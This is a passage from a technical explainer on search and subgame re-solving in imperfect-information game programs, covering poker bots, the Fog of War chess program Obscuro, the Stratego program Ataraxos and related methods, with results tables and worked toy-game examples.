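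After four days of training on one graphics processor, the program beat Slumbot by 13.5 ± 36.7 mbb/hand over 900,000 hands, which is effectively a tie. Local best response (LBR) lost to it by 1,623 ± 159 mbb/hand. In this version of the test, LBR has to check or call before the turn and can then fold, call, bet the pot or go all-in. Under the same rules, LBR beat the 2016 Slumbot by about 4,000 mbb/hand and lost to DeepStack by 383 mbb/hand.

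This doesn't show that the new program is harder to exploit than DeepStack, because LBR isn't allowed to fold in the first two rounds and so loses more to a program that bets heavily there. But neither the new program nor Slumbot searches, and they are about equal in direct play (measured against a newer version of Slumbot), yet LBR found a huge weakness only in Slumbot. This suggests that abstraction caused much of the weakness in older programs, and that a program can avoid that weakness without searching during play.

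### Is search still needed?

A program can now match Slumbot without search, but the two with the largest published margins here, ReBeL and GTO Wizard AI, both use it. They also differ from the September 2026 program in their networks and training, so search may not be the only reason they did better. That program's developers left search out to test their training method, which they say could be combined with search.

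Extra computation during play also helped a language model, although its reasoning isn't a search over ranges. GPT-5.4 lost 575 mbb/hand when it answered immediately and 178 mbb/hand when it could reason at length first.

Two more direct tests compare a strategy with and without search. Modicum's blueprint lost to both opponents without search and beat both with it, but the blueprint was coarse and had plenty of room for improvement. Kubicek and colleagues added search to networks trained in much the same way as the September 2026 program. In small games, including Leduc hold'em, search made weak strategies much less exploitable. It made the best Leduc strategy slightly worse, probably because the searches were too short and relied on noisy estimates. In games too large for them to measure exploitability, search improved results against opponents that spent the same extra time on more training.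 They didn't test full hold'em, where even a strong network is probably much further from equilibrium than their best Leduc strategy.

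## Does the method carry over to games with more hidden information?

Libratus and DeepStack compute a strategy for every private hand a player might hold. Hold'em has at most 1,326 hands for each player and about 1.6 million pairs of hands, few enough to keep in memory. Stratego, a board game in which two players each arrange 40 pieces in secret, has more than 10^33 arrangements. DeepStack's method would need a range with a probability for each arrangement, which no computer could store. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, argue that this is why such methods have worked only in games where little is hidden.

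A program can't solve a subgame by considering only the pieces it actually has, because the opponent's best play depends on all the pieces the program might have. The strongest program for Fog of War chess leaves out most of these possibilities, and the strongest Stratego program improves its strategy only at its current decision.

### When almost nothing is public

Poker players all see the same public cards and bets, so a program can easily list the deals that fit the public state. In Fog of War chess, players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. To build the corresponding set of positions, called the common-knowledge set, a program would have to start with the positions that fit its own observations, add those that would fit the opponent's observations in any of them, then add those that would fit its own observations in any of these, and so on until it finds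 no new positions.

In *Subgame solving without common knowledge*, Zhang and Sandholm (2021) describe a small game in which the common-knowledge set is as large as possible. Chance draws a number from 1 to 100, and the players then choose heads or tails for stakes that depend on it. Player 1 learns only which of the pairs 2–3, 4–5, 6–7 and so on contains the number, and Player 2 learns only which of the pairs 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and so on contains it. If the number is 50, Player 1 knows that it is 50 or 51, and so that Player 2 has been told either 49–50 or 51–52. If Player 2 has been told 49–50, he must consider that the number may be 49, in which case Player 1 would think it might be 48. This reasoning continues down to 1 and up to 100, so the common-knowledge set contains all 100 numbers even though each player has narrowed the number down to two.

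*General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) estimates how large the common-knowledge set can get in Fog of War chess. Suppose every pawn is blocked by an enemy pawn and each side's other eight pieces move around behind its own pawns. Each side can then arrange those pieces in about 2 × 10^9 ways. A player may have to consider that many positions, and the common-knowledge set has about 4 × 10^18. Players rarely face this much uncertainty in real games, because both try to find out where the other's pieces are. In a sample of 1,000 games, the program had an average of 17,264 positions to consider.

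### Leaving out distant possibilities

The 2021 paper introduced knowledge-limited subgame solving, which keeps only the possibilities closest to what the player knows. In the number game, a Player 1 who has been told 50–51 would do the following:

1. Recompute the strategy for 50 and 51.
2. Keep 49 and 52, because Player 2 may think they are possible, but leave Player 1's strategy for them as it is in the blueprint.
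3. Drop the other 96 numbers. Player 1's strategy there doesn't change, so Player 2's best replies don't either.
4. Build a gadget game from what is left and solve it.

Because the solver still accounts for what the opponent may wrongly believe, it can find bluffs. But re-solving this way can make a strategy more exploitable, even with a gadget game.

Zhang and Sandholm prove this with another game. Only Player 1 sees a number from 1 to 100, and both players choose heads or tails. Player 2 wins a dollar if the choices match and loses a dollar if they don't. Player 1's blueprint picks heads 52% of the time whatever the number, so Player 2 can win 4 cents a game by always picking heads. When Player 1 re-solves for the number 37, the strategy for the other 99 numbers stays fixed. The best correction is to always pick tails on 37, which lowers the overall frequency of heads to about 51.5%. But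 a program that re-solves for whatever number comes up will make the same correction for every number, so it will always pick tails and can lose a dollar a game. The same problem arises when several subgames each use the whole of a gift.

The 2021 paper gives two ways to restore safety:

- **Update the blueprint.** The program saves each solution in the blueprint but uses it only from the next game onward. In the example, the first three numbers to come up would switch to tails and the fourth would switch most of the way. Heads would then be at exactly 50% overall, so the other 96 wouldn't need to change. In a large game, storing all these solutions may take too much memory.
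- **Limit where the program re-solves.** Before play, the program chooses at random where it may re-solve, so that no two of the chosen situations affect each other. All hundred numbers in the example do, so it could re-solve for each at most 1% of the time. With no hidden information, it could always re-solve.

A weaker guarantee holds without either restriction. If the blueprint is an exact equilibrium, the re-solved strategy can lose on average only to an opponent who deviates from equilibrium play and so becomes exploitable too. The guarantee doesn't help much in practice, because the blueprint in the example was already close to equilibrium.

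*Opponent-Limited Online Search for Imperfect Information Games* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2023) presents a variant and proves it safe. Zhang and Sandholm object that its strict conditions force the new strategy to stay close to the blueprint, a serious drawback when the blueprint is bad. Liu and colleagues also propose a further reduction for larger games, which improved play in a two-player version of Mahjong too large for the older methods.

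The unsafe version did little harm in tests. Zhang and Sandholm weakened blueprints for small games by forcing them to play partly at random, then re-solved at every decision. With payoffs on a scale from −1 to 1, exploitability fell from 0.181 to 0.125 in liar's dice and from 0.0207 to 0.0191 in Leduc hold'em. It fell in all nine of the ordinary games and variants they tried, and rose only in the number game with overlapping pairs, from 0.0013 to 0.0098.

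### Obscuro

The first Fog of War chess program to use the method lost 9–1 to the world's top-rated player in 2021. Its successor, Obscuro, chooses a move as follows:

1. List every position that fits what it has seen so far.
2. Take the search tree from its previous move. If the tree contains fewer than 256 of the listed positions, add more at random.
3. Remove positions that are too distant to matter, and build a gadget game with alternative payoffs from the previous solution, adjusted for gifts.
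4. Improve the strategies with a form of CFR+ while extending the tree along promising lines, much as Student of Games does. The chess engine Stockfish evaluates the new positions.
5. Choose among at most three of the most probable moves.

Obscuro also recomputes its own strategy for positions that it has ruled out but its opponent may not have, like 49 and 52 in the number game. Zhang and Sandholm say this helps it find bluffs that take many moves to work. Obscuro scored 58% against a version that left those strategies fixed.

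Obscuro has no blueprint for the whole game. It uses the solution from its previous move as one, but that solution covers only a limited number of moves ahead. Obscuro therefore has no complete strategy to compare the new one with, and Zhang and Sandholm acknowledge that their method has no worst-case guarantee. Obscuro also uses Stockfish, which evaluates each position as if both players could see the whole board, although in games with hidden information a single value per position can lead a search to bad strategies. Zhang and Sandholm expected in 2021 that a deep enough search would make up for this.

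| Opponent | Games | Obscuro's score |
|---|---|---|
| The 2021 program | 1,000 | 85.1% |
| Players rated 1450 to 2006 | 100 | 97% |
| The top-ranked player | 20 | 80% (16 wins, 4 losses) |

Obscuro ran on a desktop computer with a six-core processor when it played against people. The top-ranked player had one night to study the first ten games before playing the other ten, far less time than Libratus's opponents had to look for weaknesses.

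Much of Obscuro's strength comes from Stockfish's evaluation. Obscuro scored 81.9% against a version of itself that used a simple count of pieces and visible squares instead. That version still scored 55% against the 2021 program, so Obscuro's search is also better than the 2021 program's. With 16 seconds a move, Obscuro scored 52.3% against itself with 8 seconds.

The program also did better when it played only its most probable moves, scoring 70.2% against a version that could choose from more moves. But this makes the program more predictable, as postprocessing does for Libratus, and the opponent in that test never tried to exploit this.

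### One learning step per move

Ataraxos, the Stratego program by Sokota and colleagues, doesn't build a subgame. It learns by a policy-gradient algorithm, which makes moves more likely if they turn out better than expected. Like the September 2026 poker program, it trains through self-play with a penalty for changing the strategy too much. One network arranges the pieces, another moves them, and a third, the belief network, predicts the opponent's hidden pieces from earlier play.

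During play, Ataraxos does the following before each move:

1. Use the belief network to sample possible arrangements of the opponent's pieces.
2. For each candidate move, play on from these positions, with the move network choosing for both sides.
3. Stop after 40 moves and average the network's estimates of who is winning. This gives each candidate a value.
4. Carry out one more learning step, for the current decision only, and pick a move from the updated probabilities.

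Let $\pi$ be the network's current probabilities for the candidate moves and $q$ their values. The learning step chooses new probabilities $\pi'$ that maximize

$$\sum_a \pi'(a)\,q(a) \;-\; \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi',\pi) \;-\; \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi',\rho),$$

where KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, $\rho$ is a fixed reference strategy, and $\eta$ and $\alpha$ set the size of the penalties. Without the last term, the solution multiplies each old probability by $e^{\eta q(a)}$ and rescales. Suppose two moves each have a probability of 50%, the first is worth 0.02 more, and $\eta$ is 50. The new probabilities are then 73% and 27%. A search that simply took the best move would play the first one every time.

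In *The Update-Equivalence Framework for Decision-Time Planning* (2023), Sokota, Farina and colleagues explain why this can work without considering what the program would do with other pieces. The search gives the same probabilities at this decision as another round of training would, so it is as sound as the training algorithm. For cooperative games, they prove that a small enough step never makes the players' joint strategy worse. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, their search did at least as well as methods based on public information while using about a hundredth of the search time. For games between opponents, they rely on the observation that this kind of training reliably approaches equilibrium in practice.

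Like unsafe re-solving, the search assumes that the opponent has been following a particular strategy, here Ataraxos's own. The penalties limit the damage if that assumption is wrong. The table shows their effect in Elo ratings, where a 123-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 67%.

| Version of Ataraxos | Rating |
|---|---|
| Move network without search | 2,095 |
| Search as used in the match | 2,218 |
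| The same, but guessing pieces as if the opponent moved at random | 2,148 |
| The same, with no penalty for leaving the network's strategy | 1,733 |

Without that penalty, searching is much worse than not searching. Sokota and colleagues think the search then exploits quirks of the move network that other opponents don't share.

Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion who knew that the program wouldn't adapt to him. It won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. It then won 38 of 40 games against visitors at the 2025 world championship. Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000. DeepNash, an earlier Stratego program from DeepMind, used almost no search. Sokota and colleagues estimate that it cost at least $3 million to train. It lost to Niemeijer in a 2023 demonstration.

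Much of Ataraxos's strength comes from training rather than search. In Barrage, a version of Stratego with eight pieces a side, the network alone beat Niemeijer by 26 wins to 21 with 3 draws. With search it won by 31 to 14 with 5 draws, even though he had already played 50 games against a similar opponent. The improvement is plausible, but 50 games per version are too few to rule out luck. Sokota and colleagues also note that one learning step can improve a strategy only by a limited amount, however long the program searches.

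### Many learning steps

Kubicek and colleagues let the program keep training during play. Their August 2026 paper also brings back the gadget game, without ever building it in full:

1. A belief network samples a possible hidden state. The sampling depends on chance and the program's own earlier choices, but not on the opponent's.
2. A small temporary network decides whether the opponent enters the subgame or declines. Declining is worth what the blueprint's network estimates for the opponent in that situation.
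3. The program plays the game out from the sampled state and updates its main network. If the opponent would rarely enter from this state, the update is small.
4. It repeats this until time runs out, then chooses its action.

The program never has to list the hidden states, so their number doesn't directly limit the method. After each game, the program restores the original network, because training for one situation can spoil play in others.

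Kubicek and colleagues also study what happens without a gadget game when the program trains with a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference strategy, such as the blueprint. They prove that if the reference strategy is close to equilibrium, the new strategy stays close to it even after training has fully converged. Neither player can gain much by leaving a nearly perfect strategy, so a larger change would cost more in penalties than it could earn. If $\epsilon$ is the two players' combined exploitability under the reference strategy, $\eta$ now stands for the strength of the penalty, and $R$ is the largest payoff, the new combined exploitability is at most

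$$\epsilon + R\sqrt{\frac{4\epsilon}{\eta}}.$$

This bound applies when the program retrains its strategy for the whole game. If it retrains only for a subgame, with an assumed range for the opponent, the bound holds inside that subgame, but exploitability in the full game can rise beyond it. The proof also represents a strategy as probabilities over complete plans or sequences of actions, whereas the networks output probabilities separately for each decision.

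Rock-paper-scissors for a dollar shows how the penalty helps in a subgame. Suppose the opponent has picked in secret, and in the blueprint they choose paper 34% of the time and rock and scissors 33% each. Unsafe re-solving always plays scissors and can lose a dollar a game to an opponent who switches to rock. With an equal mix as the reference strategy and $\eta = 0.2$, the value used in the experiments, the re-solved strategy is about 32% rock, 33% paper and 35% scissors, and it loses less than 2 cents a game at worst. This protection depends on a good blueprint. If the blueprint opponent instead picks paper 60% of the time and the others 20% each, the strategy with the same penalty plays scissors 87% of the time and can lose 75 cents a game.

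In their own tests on rock-paper-scissors with nearly perfect blueprints, the fixed reference kept the strategy close to equilibrium. When the reference changed with the strategy, as it does in ordinary training, the strategy gradually became exploitable.

The small-game tests from the previous section also included five-card Goofspiel and Battleship on a 2 × 2 board. Every method improved weak blueprints, including the single step that Ataraxos uses, and the sampled gadget game helped most. One likely reason is that the training keeps some probability on every action, which Kubíček and colleagues had found leads to better solutions of gadget games. With the strongest blueprints, the sampled gadget game made play slightly worse in both Goofspiel and Leduc hold'em.

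On larger Battleship boards, with 10 or 30 seconds per decision, continued training during play won more than 80% of games against a blueprint that got the same extra training time. A single learning step helped only slightly. Training without a gadget game often did better than training with one, but these matches don't measure exploitability. Kubicek and colleagues didn't test the method on Stratego, so it isn't clear how much it would improve Ataraxos.

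### Grouping the hidden states

*Look-Ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubíček and Lisý, 2025) applies continual re-solving to a smaller version of the game. The program, LAMIR, learns from sample games how to group similar situations and what each action leads to. It then re-solves this simplified game with CFR+ and a gadget game.

The method works even when more than 10^18 hidden states are consistent with one public state. In Goofspiel with 10 to 15 cards, LAMIR won between 54% and 80% of games against a policy-gradient program without search. Its win rate depended on how it grouped situations. With 15 cards, it won 80% of games when grouping by legal actions and 62% when grouping by the strategy the program had learned.

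This is close to the card abstraction in older poker programs, except that here the program learns the groups itself. It has the same weakness. CFR also isn't guaranteed to converge in the simplified versions of Stratego, Fog of War chess or Battleship. LAMIR isn't designed for games with chance events, so it doesn't yet suit poker.

### What the newer methods keep from Libratus

All of these programs still recompute part of their strategy for the current situation. They differ more in whether they have a blueprint and in how they guard against an opponent who played differently earlier in the game.

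| Program or method | Blueprint | What it recomputes | Protection against earlier deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libratus | a solved abstraction | play with every possible hand, to the end | gadget game after the first solve |
| Obscuro | only the solution from its last move | play in positions close to what it knows | gadget game, with no worst-case guarantee |
| Ataraxos | trained networks | the current decision | only the limit on the size of its learning step |
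| Training during play (Kubicek and colleagues) | trained networks | a temporary copy of the network | sampled gadget game or a fixed reference strategy |
| LAMIR | a trained network, used to estimate later play | a short lookahead over groups of situations | gadget game within the simplified game |
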